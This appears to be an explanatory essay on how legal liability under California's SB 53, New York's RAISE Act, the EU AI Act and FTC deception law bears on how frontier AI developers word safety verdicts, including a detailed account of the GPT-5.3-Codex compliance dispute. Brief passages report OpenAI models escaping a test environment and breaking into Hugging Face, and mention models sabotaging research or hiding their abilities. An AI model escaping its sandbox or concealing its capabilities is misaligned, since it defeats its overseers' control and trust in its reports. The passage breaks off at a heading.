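# Legal liability for explicit AI safety claims and its effect on how safety reports are worded

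## What is a safety verdict, and what makes one hedged?

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, publish documents about whether those models could contribute to a catastrophe such as a biological attack or a large cyberattack. Some state a conclusion, while others give test scores and qualified remarks and leave the conclusion to the reader. Because a stated conclusion can turn out to be wrong, it is useful for holding a company to account, but it also gives a regulator, a customer or a shareholder something to sue over. Legal liability might make developers more careful about what they claim, but it might also lead them to write claims that no later fact could contradict.

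A safety report is any document in which a developer publishes its assessment of a model's risks. Most developers issue a system card (or model card) with each new model, describing the safety tests they ran on it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) argues that publishing such documents builds trust by supplying evidence for safety claims and lets outsiders scrutinise the testing methods. Google DeepMind also publishes separate reports on severe risks. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applies a safety framework, which is a policy setting out how a developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Google DeepMind's framework covers weapons information, cybersecurity, automated machine-learning research and harmful manipulation.

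The developer usually writes the report itself. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety framework of Claude's developer Anthropic, describes how the company prepares a Risk Report every three to six months. In-house experts assess the risks and write a draft, then colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders comment on it. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve the text and send it to the board. The policy does not mention lawyers in these steps, though it allows redactions for legal compliance. Each report must assess the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the company thinks the benefits justify it.

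Outside bodies write companion documents. One such body is METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 of METR's own model evaluation reports, the earliest from March 2023. METR accepts no payment for these evaluations.

*When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) lists researchers, regulators, journalists, business customers, civil-society groups, internal safety committees and future auditors as readers of safety reports. Investors belong on the list too. The mix of readers matters legally because consumer law and securities law protect different people, and a sentence that an expert reads correctly may deceive a customer.

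### From a test result to a verdict

In an invented example, a developer recruits 120 volunteers with no training in biology and asks each to plan a laboratory procedure that is a harmless stand-in for one step in making a dangerous pathogen. Half may use the new model with its safeguards switched off, and the other half may use only internet search. Nine of the 60 people with the model produce a workable plan, compared with six of the 60 without it. The success rates are 15% and 10%, a difference of 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −7 to +17 points. Both the counts and the statistics calculated from them are results.

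A safety verdict is a stated conclusion that a model's risk is, or is not, below some level. Here it might be "The model does not meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon." To reach that verdict from the trial, the developer has to decide how much extra success counts as meaningful. If the line is 20 points, the whole interval lies below it and the verdict looks reasonable, at least for this task. If the line is 10 points, the interval extends above it, and the developer should conclude from the same data that the trial was too small to tell. The developer also has to assume that the stand-in task resembles the real one, which adding more volunteers cannot establish.

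Samadi traces the same jump in a real report, OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The card rated the model's persuasive ability a "medium" risk. The model's articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, though they did better in three of twelve comparisons. Its voice mode was rated "low". The overall rating was "medium" because the model's text had "marginally" crossed a threshold set in advance. Readers could not learn the company's conclusion from the twelve comparisons alone, but if they remember only the label, they lose most of the evidence.

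AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) found that reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic gave test scores and conclusions but mostly did not explain how the scores led to the conclusions. For example, OpenAI's o3 model matched or beat a human expert baseline on three of four biology tests, but OpenAI still placed it below the danger threshold without saying what score would have put it above. Older safety-critical industries such as nuclear power and aerospace have long supplied this reasoning in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context.

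There can also be good reasons not to give a verdict. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a format for collecting published AI test scores, assigns no grades or pass marks because whether a score is good enough depends on the jurisdiction and the use. That seems right for a catalogue, but it is less satisfying from a developer, which has already decided that the model is safe enough to release and presumably has reasons for that decision.

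### What kinds of claim a safety report makes

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for papers at a leading machine-learning conference and draws much the same line between result and verdict. A descriptive claim gives a score, while a normative claim asserts that the model is safe enough or that its safeguards are adequate. A claim counts as normative if authors use the score to argue for a release decision, a threshold finding or the adequacy of a safeguard. The line can be hard to draw. One of the paper's sample safety claims is that a model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on a standard test, which is only a score until someone uses it to argue for one of those conclusions.

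A *capability* claim says what a model can or cannot do. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) judges Claude Opus 4.6 to be far from able to fully automate research and development in key domains. A *threshold* claim places the model above or below a line set by the developer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) makes one when it states that GPT-6 Astra "meets our Critical threshold" for cybersecurity. A *mitigation adequacy* claim says whether the safeguards are sufficient. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with "High" capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized", so a decision to release such a model rests on a claim of this kind.

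Claims about the *sufficiency of evaluation* say that the tests were good enough to support the conclusion. Anthropic's February report includes one: it does not believe that the model's capacity for deception is great enough to invalidate the evidence. Claims about *residual risk* say how much danger remains once the safeguards are in place, and that report rates the remaining risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". (Vishwarupe and colleagues also list findings that a dangerous capability is absent under a stated test regime. These are capability claims in the negative, and they are the ones a worried reader most wants.)

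These kinds of verdict can be true or false independently of each other. AI Lab Watch describes cybersecurity tests in which Meta made little effort to draw out its model's full ability. When other researchers repeated the tests with better methods, the success rate on one set rose from 5% to 100%. The model still did not have dangerous capabilities, so Meta's verdict about its capabilities was true, but its claim that the tests had ruled them out was false. Anyone writing a rule that punishes false safety claims has to decide which of these two claims it covers.

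### Four ways to hedge

A hedge is wording that weakens a claim's force or scope. Hedges affect claims in different ways, though critics of safety reports tend to treat hedging as one habit. The useful check is whether the hedged sentence is still falsifiable, meaning that someone can name a later observation that would show it to be wrong. The table applies this check to the invented verdict and four rewrites of it.

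| Hedge | Sentence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| None | The model does not meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon. | Evidence of such help, once "meaningfully" has a definition |
| Belief | We believe that the model does not meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon. | The same evidence, as to the model; internal records of doubt, as to the belief |
| Scope | For people with no biology training, the model raises success on our planning task by less than 20 percentage points over internet search. | A larger trial of the same design that finds a gain of 20 points or more |
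| Probability | We put at 3% the chance that an outside trial of 1,000 novices, due within a year, will find a gain of 20 points or more. | A poor record across many such forecasts |
| Open wording | The model may offer some help to some users, and we cannot rule out that this help is meaningful. | No finding about the model |

A belief hedge doesn't change the content of a claim. *Hedged testimony*, a work of philosophy, compares "The corgi splooted" with "The corgi splooted, I think": both present the same event, but the speaker is less committed to it in the second. "We believe" works this way in a safety report. It also adds a claim about what the company believes, which can be true even if the claim about the model is false.

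The scope hedge in the table makes the claim smaller but more precise, because it replaces "meaningfully" with a number and names the people and the task. Vishwarupe and colleagues would require a similar scope statement, saying which version of the model the testers used, in what environment, with which safeguards and other components in place, and what uncertainty remains. If nobody outside the company can inspect the evidence, even in confidence, they want the report's authors to narrow the claim until the evidence supports it. But limiting the scope can also leave a claim with little content. "In our tests, we saw no meaningful help" will always be true if the company has described its tests honestly, because it is about a past event, though most readers will take it to be about the product.

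A stated probability such as "3%" can be scored, although it looks evasive because no single outcome contradicts it. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast *p* and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 3% scores 0.0009 if the event does not happen and 0.9409 if it does, while a noncommittal 50% scores 0.25 either way. If the forecaster privately thinks the chance is *q*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when *p* = *q*, so forecasters do best by stating their real opinion. A single forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, but over a hundred forecasts of 3%, about three of the events should happen, and fifteen would strongly suggest that the forecasts were too low. Catastrophes are too rare to be scored this way, which is why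 the sentence in the table forecasts a trial result and not an attack. Ratings such as "very low" can't be scored because they don't include a number.

Open wording is the hedge that can leave a claim with no content. The last sentence in the table would be true whether the model was useless or made all the difference. The phrase "cannot rule out" can still be informative, though. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. The post defined that level (roughly, finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help) and reported that OpenAI had paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. No later finding about Astra could have contradicted the sentence, but readers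 knew what the company was unsure about and what it was doing in the meantime. Four weeks later, OpenAI stated without a hedge that Astra met the Critical threshold.

Uncertainty can also change the verdict. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk (the risk from models acting against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the argument claim by claim and notes that it leads to "very low", but that the company settles on "low" because it has become less certain. He agrees with that choice but disputes several steps in the argument.

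### The legal terms

In law, a statement is *false* if it did not match the facts when the speaker made it. A later disaster does not by itself prove that a safety verdict was false, since unlikely things happen, but a later discovery sometimes does. Suppose a June report says that a model cannot guide a novice through a dangerous procedure, and testers show in December that it can. If nobody has changed the model or its safeguards since June, the verdict was false when the report made it.

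A statement can be *misleading* even if every word of it is true. If the invented developer published its trial of 120 volunteers but not a second trial in which the model raised success by 30 points, the published report would be a *half-truth*, meaning it misleads because of what it leaves out. The omission would also be *material*, meaning important enough to matter to the decision of the reader the law protects, whereas a misprinted volunteer count probably would not be.

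Fraud requires *scienter*, which means knowing that a statement is false or being reckless about whether it is true. An honest mistake by a careful team does not meet this requirement, though some laws penalise false statements regardless of the speaker's state of mind. *Puffery* is praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on, such as "we take safety extremely seriously", and courts do not treat it as grounds for a lawsuit.

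Who brings the case also matters. A public authority, such as a state attorney general, can usually seek penalties without having suffered a loss. A private plaintiff, such as a customer or shareholder, generally has to show a loss and connect it to the statement. Some statutes exclude private plaintiffs. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, lets only the state attorney general seek its civil penalties. It also contains a false-statement provision, a clause that forbids false or misleading statements on a given subject, here catastrophic risk.

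The scope-hedged sentence in the table gives a plaintiff a number and a repeatable test, while the open one gives almost nothing to work with. Readers who want to hold a developer to account need that number and test, but a cautious lawyer might strike the sentence out because it includes them. A hedge is not evidence of a cautious lawyer, though, since a scientist with no fear of court would also hedge a result with an interval of −7 to +17 points. Liability would also do some good if it deterred unsupported verdicts of the sort AI Lab Watch complained about. The worry is that a developer will reach a conclusion and keep it out of the report.

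When a developer publishes its conclusion, outsiders can challenge it. Anthropic's February report rated the risk from automated research and development "very low". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), written with access to some unpublished material, found that the report did not adequately support this rating. If Anthropic had published only its test results, METR could have criticised the tests but would have had no rating to dispute.

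## When does a safety claim break the frontier AI laws?

METR could say publicly that Anthropic's report did not support its rating, but it could not penalise the company. Under SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, California's attorney general can sue over a false safety claim. Within six weeks, a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking the law.

### What SB 53 forbids

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large frontier developers from making such a statement about whether they have implemented, or are complying with, their own safety frameworks. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including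 later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

As the act is worded, the ban applies to any statement a developer makes, including in a blog post or interview. The act requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, which can be part of a system card, but it doesn't limit the ban to that report. An online summary, *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, complains that this gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk.

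The subject matter is narrower than it first appears. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct by the model:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
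- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

GPT-4o's "medium" rating for persuasion would probably fall outside this definition, even if OpenAI had badly misjudged the risk. The act also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form elsewhere. This exclusion fits the invented trial's use of internet search as its baseline.

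Within those limits, the ban seems to cover most kinds of safety verdict. Claims about capabilities or thresholds concern the risk itself, and claims that safeguards are adequate concern how the risk is managed. Meta's claim that its tests had ruled out dangerous cyber capabilities is a harder case, because the tests had not ruled them out but the model did lack them. A court could still treat the claim as a violation, since testing is part of how a company manages risk.

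It is less clear whether such an error is material, because the act does not define "materially" or specify the intended reader. The legislature's findings mention giving "the government and the public" accurate information, so a court might ask whether the error would have mattered to a policymaker or an ordinary citizen.

### Honest mistakes

The ban does not apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances". Suppose the invented developer sets its 20-point line before the trial, asks outside biologists whether the planning task resembles the real one, and then publishes its verdict that the model does not meaningfully help a novice. A year later, a larger trial of the same model finds a gain of 30 points. The verdict was false, but the exemption should apply because the developer believed it and had decent grounds for it.

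But a developer can easily lose the exemption. If nobody at the company had checked whether the planning task resembled the real one, the attorney general could argue that publishing the verdict was unreasonable, even if the staff sincerely believed it. And if the executives had privately accepted a biologist's warning that the model was dangerous, the verdict would lack good faith, however good the published evidence looked. SB 53 is therefore stricter than fraud law, because a sincere but careless developer can violate it.

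The exemption is in the past tense, which suggests that a court would judge a verdict by what the developer knew when it published it. The act contains no express duty to correct an old verdict when new evidence arrives, although a developer that repeated the verdict would be making a new statement with worse grounds. Nor does the act specify who has to prove good faith and reasonableness. (Its section on retaliation against whistleblowers does assign the burden of proof, so the legislature knew how to do it.)

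Developers may redact their reports to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator can then compare that text with the public version. A redaction that hid a contrary result without description would look a lot like a half-truth.

### Who pays, and who can sue

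A large frontier developer that makes a forbidden statement faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can bring the case. The act doesn't define a violation, so a false verdict that appears in a system card, a blog post and an interview might count once or three times. Smaller frontier developers are in an odd position: the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk binds them, but the penalty section applies only to large developers. (Whether someone could enforce the ban through California's unfair competition law is a separate question.)

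The same penalty applies to a large developer that fails to publish a required document, report a serious incident or comply with its own safety framework. The exemption for good faith and reasonableness appears only in the subdivision on false statements. A company that sincerely misreads its own framework could therefore escape liability for claiming to have followed it but still owe a penalty for not following it.

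This liability was larger in earlier versions of the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a September bill analysis, lists the changes legislators made to meet opponents' concerns. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the exemption, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure rules. Developers now send summaries of those assessments confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it.

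The loss of independent audits may be the change that most affects false claims. Under an earlier analysis by the same committee, audits were to start in 2030, to give AI auditors time to build up an industry. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that without audits, the act has no mechanism to verify that companies keep their commitments. The attorney general has to learn about a false verdict from another source, such as employees. Those who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents can report a violation to the attorney general's office, and the act forbids their employer to retaliate. The amendments removed contractors from that protection.

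SB 53 also doesn't require a developer to reach a conclusion. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, but, as the committee noted, the act sets no standard for what those summaries conclude. A report with test scores and no conclusion could satisfy the act, unless the developer had promised more in its own framework. OpenAI, for example, undertakes in its Preparedness Framework to publish its reasons for deploying major releases. If a developer includes a promise like that in its SB 53 framework, the duty to comply with that framework makes the promise legally binding, but the developer can avoid the obligation by leaving the promise out.

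### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 forbade large developers to knowingly make false or materially misleading statements or omissions "in or regarding" the documents that the act required. That would cover a safety report and an interview about the report, but not a general remark about catastrophic risk or a false statement made through carelessness. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's SB 53. According to her office's December 2025 announcement of the deal, the attorney general could sue large developers for failing to submit required reports or for making false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The announcement did not specify whether a false statement has to appear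 in a filing or could be a public remark, which is the most important difference between New York and California for a developer deciding what to put in a blog post.

The European Union's AI Act penalizes companies for giving misleading information to the regulator, but it has no equivalent of California's ban on false public statements about catastrophic risk. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model if it intentionally or negligently breaks its duties under the act, or answers a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine began in August 2026. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million, which is 600 times SB 53's maximum for one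 violation.

The EU also comes closer to requiring developers to judge whether a model is safe. Under its Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the act, developers of the most capable models send the Commission's AI Office a Model Report. The report must justify why the model's systemic risks (the EU's term for large-scale risks of this kind) are acceptable, and describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to documenting both. A developer that names those conditions comes close to making a falsifiable claim, though the public may never see it, because the Code requires developers to publish only summaries, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

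### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treated it as OpenAI's first model with "High" cybersecurity capability, meaning roughly that it could remove bottlenecks to cyberattacks at scale. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable. But the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's main cybersecurity tests, so OpenAI could not rule out that level of capability and applied the rating as a precaution.

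Five days later, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged OpenAI had breached SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Midas argued that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a High cybersecurity rating triggers safeguards against misalignment, such as a model sabotaging research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

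OpenAI had effectively conceded part of this in the system card. It was monitoring its staff's use of the model, but asynchronously, so the monitoring could not stop harm as it happened. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal use. A Safeguards Report is the internal document in which OpenAI sets out its protections and the remaining risk. The dispute is over whether the framework required such protections.

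OpenAI also wrote in the card that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that any internal deployment of a model with High cyber capability needed these safeguards. According to the card, the company meant that they are necessary only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI believed that the model lacked this ability. It promised to make the framework's wording more explicit in future versions.

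The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the Preparedness Framework in a description of risks, not in the list of safeguards. Other relevant passages support different answers to the question.

| Part of the framework | Content | Which reading it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for High cyber capability | Requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, with no mention of autonomy | Midas |
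| Risks listed beside those safeguards | A model that can bypass OpenAI's controls could, in conjunction with long-range autonomy, undermine the company's handling of all other risks | OpenAI |
| Procedure for selecting safeguards | Staff identify plausible routes to severe harm in the planned deployment, then choose safeguards for each route | OpenAI |
| Possible arguments that a misaligned model could not do severe harm | Includes an argument that the model lacks autonomous capability | Midas |
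| Planned response to long-range autonomy | Requires a misalignment safeguards report if the model is High or Critical in any tracked category | OpenAI, weakly |

OpenAI's reading has some logic. If a misaligned model can only do severe harm when it is autonomous, there is little point in guarding a model that isn't. And if High cyber capability alone already triggered the safeguards, the last passage in the table would be partly redundant. But the list of arguments includes a lack of autonomy as something to demonstrate when assessing the safeguards, which suggests that OpenAI should have written the report and made that argument in it. The plainest sentence also supports Midas's reading, since the safeguards entry begins with "Require" and has no autonomy condition.

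Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, wrote on X that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him, and Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis from April 2025, is better evidence because it predates the dispute over this model. It treated the reading Midas later adopted as likely but not certain, saying that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment.

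### Was the model autonomous?

Even if OpenAI's reading is right, its defence depends on the safety judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" this ability in proxy evaluations and that internal experts had confirmed the finding. OpenAI was less definite in the system card, where it said that it did "not yet have evidence" of the ability but also had no robust tests or threshold for it, and was relying on proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model completes by typing commands into a computer.

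The published evidence was mixed, but tests by the security firm Irregular are good support for OpenAI. The model completed none of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that the model consistently failed to keep its reasoning coherent across stages or to adapt when an early assumption turned out to be wrong.

On OpenAI's own simulated networks, however, the model succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight for its predecessor. According to the system card, this suggests "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of work on a task. Mowshowitz notes that it scored 77.3% on the newer version of TerminalBench, the proxy that OpenAI had named, up from 64% for the previous model. Without a published threshold, readers can't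 tell what score would have counted as autonomy.

OpenAI also treated its two uncertainties differently. It could not rule out High capability in cybersecurity, so it treated the model as having it, but it had no direct evidence of long-range autonomy and assumed that the model lacked it. Mowshowitz argues that a company which can't rule out an ability should treat the model as having it. OpenAI could reply that its framework classes long-range autonomy as a research category, an area that can't yet be measured rigorously, and so sets no threshold to which a precautionary rule could apply. That is a fair description of the framework, but it weakens the conclusion about autonomy, because a company can truthfully say "we do not yet have evidence that the model has this ability" about any ability it has not learned to test for.

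### How the law would apply

If Midas is right about the framework, OpenAI may have failed to comply with it, and good faith is no defence to that charge. A court would have to decide what the framework required and whether OpenAI's use of the model counted as large-scale internal deployment. Midas's complaint focused on the public release, but the safeguards entry concerns use inside the company. OpenAI's good faith might still affect the severity of the violation, and so the size of the penalty.

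A false-statement charge would be harder to prove. OpenAI's spokesperson told Nolan that the company was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. If that was wrong, OpenAI could still invoke the exemption by arguing that it had believed its reading of the framework and that the wording allowed it. The system card would help, because OpenAI had used it to disclose both the weakness of its monitoring and its interpretation of the framework, so it could hardly have misled an attentive reader about either. The statement about autonomy would get similar protection, because OpenAI disclosed in the card that the tests were proxies. A developer with an ambiguous framework and candid caveats to its claims is in a strong position under this part of the act.

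More simply, OpenAI could have added the autonomy condition to the framework itself. SB 53 lets a large developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. OpenAI instead put a note in the system card and called it a clarification. If a court decided that the note changed the commitment, it would have to ask whether OpenAI had met the publication rule. Tyler Johnston, who founded Midas, told Nolan that the alleged violation was especially embarrassing because the law requires so little: a company can choose its own safety plan and change it when necessary, as long as it doesn't break the plan or lie about it.

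Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI did violate the act, but he sees an awkward incentive in the case. OpenAI is exposed because it made a good commitment and was honest about not having met it. Midas would have had much weaker grounds for accusing a developer with a vaguer framework and a less candid system card.

### No known penalty so far

The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI safety, but could not confirm or deny that any investigation existed. Press coverage of OpenAI that summer reported no penalty or lawsuit under SB 53. This doesn't show that the office rejected the complaint, since it could have been investigating confidentially.

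The complaint drew new attention in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and at least one unreleased model had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, quotes Johnston's argument that these models clearly had long-range autonomy, so OpenAI could no longer use its February defence to explain missing safeguards. The argument is persuasive for the newer models, but it has little bearing on GPT-5.3-Codex, an older and weaker model, and none on whether OpenAI's statement was reasonable in February.

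The break-in also showed that the law treats lying about an incident differently from staying silent about it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state, because the law covers only incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm and excludes this kind of safety test. But the statute also covers a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if no one is hurt, and it excludes only tests designed to elicit such deception. OpenAI's test measured hacking ability, so someone could argue that the duty applied, but they would first have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI and not simply broken out.

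Other states' officials did respond. In August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote to OpenAI on behalf of several states, criticising it for failing to confirm that its test environment was secure. The coalition included 15 states, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, but only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53. Later that month OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, asked California to strengthen it. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, the company wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity, and to require monitoring for serious incidents while models are still being trained or tested.

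By then OpenAI had also changed which document carries legal weight. On 28 May 2026 it published the Frontier Governance Framework and designated it as its framework under SB 53. Its mitigation section is much less specific than the disputed entry in the Preparedness Framework. It commits OpenAI to "appropriate safety mitigations" that fit the model's capability and deployment, and to withholding a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. This may explain why Nolan's February article called OpenAI's safety commitments legally binding while the July one called the Preparedness Framework voluntary.

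A complaint like Midas's would now be harder to bring, because it is hard to show that a company has broken a promise to take appropriate measures. OpenAI said the new document explains how it meets California and EU rules, and the timing alone doesn't show that the complaint prompted it. SB 53 still forbids OpenAI to claim falsely that it follows the older Preparedness Framework, because that is a claim about how it manages catastrophic risk.

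## Can a safety report deceive consumers in the legal sense?

SB 53's ban on false statements applies only to frontier developers' statements about catastrophic risk, but consumer protection law covers almost anything a seller tells its customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main federal rule, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids deceptive practices in commerce. Customers cannot sue under section 5, but every state has a similar law, and many of those laws allow private suits.

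### The federal test

The FTC (1983) told Congress in its Policy Statement on Deception that a claim or omission is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably.

The FTC only has to show that a claim was likely to mislead consumers, not that it actually misled anyone. Implied claims count too. Listerine's label put "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" directly before a mention of colds and sore throats, and the FTC found that this implied the mouthwash could prevent or cure colds.

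A seller is not liable for outlandish misreadings, such as the FTC's example of a shopper who believes that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But a reading can be reasonable even if most people don't share it, and a seller whose claim has two reasonable meanings is liable if either is false. If a company aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC asks how an ordinary member of that group would read it, so it would judge a prescription drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know.

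A claim is material if it is likely to affect a consumer's choice or use of a product. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve health or safety are material, though a company can offer evidence to the contrary.

None of these elements concerns the company's state of mind. Proving that a seller meant to mislead makes the FTC's case easier, but good intentions are not a defence. In this respect section 5 is stricter than SB 53, whose good-faith exemption would excuse the invented developer whose careful verdict a larger trial later contradicted. The FTC could also use the later trial to prove that the verdict had been false all along. The FTC (1984) explained in a second policy statement that the date of the evidence doesn't matter when the charge is falsity. The consequences are milder under section 5, though, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company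 for a first violation and usually seeks an order against repeating it.

### Why "our tests show" promises more than "we believe"

Advertisers must have evidence for a factual claim before they make it, a requirement called substantiation. The FTC reasons that a factual claim implies a reasonable basis for it, so a company without one deceives its customers even if the claim is true. Meta drew a correct conclusion from weak cybersecurity tests. If it had advertised that conclusion to customers, the lack of evidence could have been a violation by itself. However, the FTC says it is often inappropriate to bring a case once later evidence has proved the claim true.

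The amount of evidence a company needs depends on how it words its claim. A company that writes "tests prove" must have at least the support it advertises. The FTC's guide *Dietary Supplements* gives the example of a seller who writes that "university studies prove" a benefit and so must have university studies that prove it. A developer that writes "our tests show that the model does not meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon" is making one claim about the model and another about its tests. With a 10-point threshold for meaningful help, the hypothetical trial of 120 volunteers was too small to settle the question, so the developer would be advertising proof that it didn't have.

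When a claim mentions no evidence, the FTC expects the company to have a reasonable basis for it. To decide what is reasonable, the FTC considers the type of claim, the product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts think is reasonable. These factors conflict when the claim is about a model's biological weapons risk. The potential harm calls for very strong evidence, but large trials with human volunteers are expensive, and experts have not settled how much testing is enough.

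Adding "we believe" to a safety claim probably does not reduce the evidence a developer needs by much. The FTC generally leaves opinions alone if consumers understand where they come from and what their limits are. It will act, however, if the company does not honestly hold the opinion, misrepresents the basis for it, or gives readers good reason to take it as fact. The FTC also generally treats an expert's opinion as a statement of fact, because consumers are entitled to rely on experts. A developer is the leading expert on its own model and has seen test results that nobody else has. It would do better to describe its evidence accurately, for example by saying that it ran one trial and that the trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

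### Caveats and the overall impression

The FTC judges an advertisement by its overall impression, so an accurate caveat does not always correct a misleading headline. In a case against Litton, a maker of microwave ovens, the headline misdescribed a survey of service technicians. The fine print disclosed that Litton had surveyed only agencies it had authorised, but the FTC found this disclosure inadequate. It accepted fine print for a less important detail about which brands the technicians serviced. The FTC has also accepted a correction in the body of an advertisement for a contest, because nobody could enter without reading it.

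Companies often put a safety claim in one document and its caveats in another. Suppose a launch announcement calls a model safe, and page 80 of the system card explains that the testers tried only English prompts. Many customers will read the announcement, but few will reach page 80. A court would probably not accept the caveat in the system card as a correction to the announcement, though it might accept the same caveat if it appeared next to the claim.

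Companies and regulators can check how people read a claim with a copy test, in which researchers show an advertisement to a sample of consumers and ask what they took it to mean. The FTC described one such test when it revised its endorsement guides in 2009. It had tested two prominent disclaimers on advertisements with customer testimonials: "Results not typical" and an explicit statement that readers were unlikely to get similar results. Neither did enough to stop people from taking the testimonials as typical. In its 2022 guidance on health products, the FTC warns that vague qualifiers such as "may" and "helps" are also unlikely to be adequate. Readers of a technical report may pay more attention to caveats than people looking at a diet advertisement, but these findings suggest that a developer can't rely on a general disclaimer.

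The same approach limits what a developer gains by writing "in our tests, we saw no meaningful help". If reasonable customers take this to mean that the product is safe, the developer needs evidence that it is safe, as well as evidence of the test results.

### Is a system card advertising?

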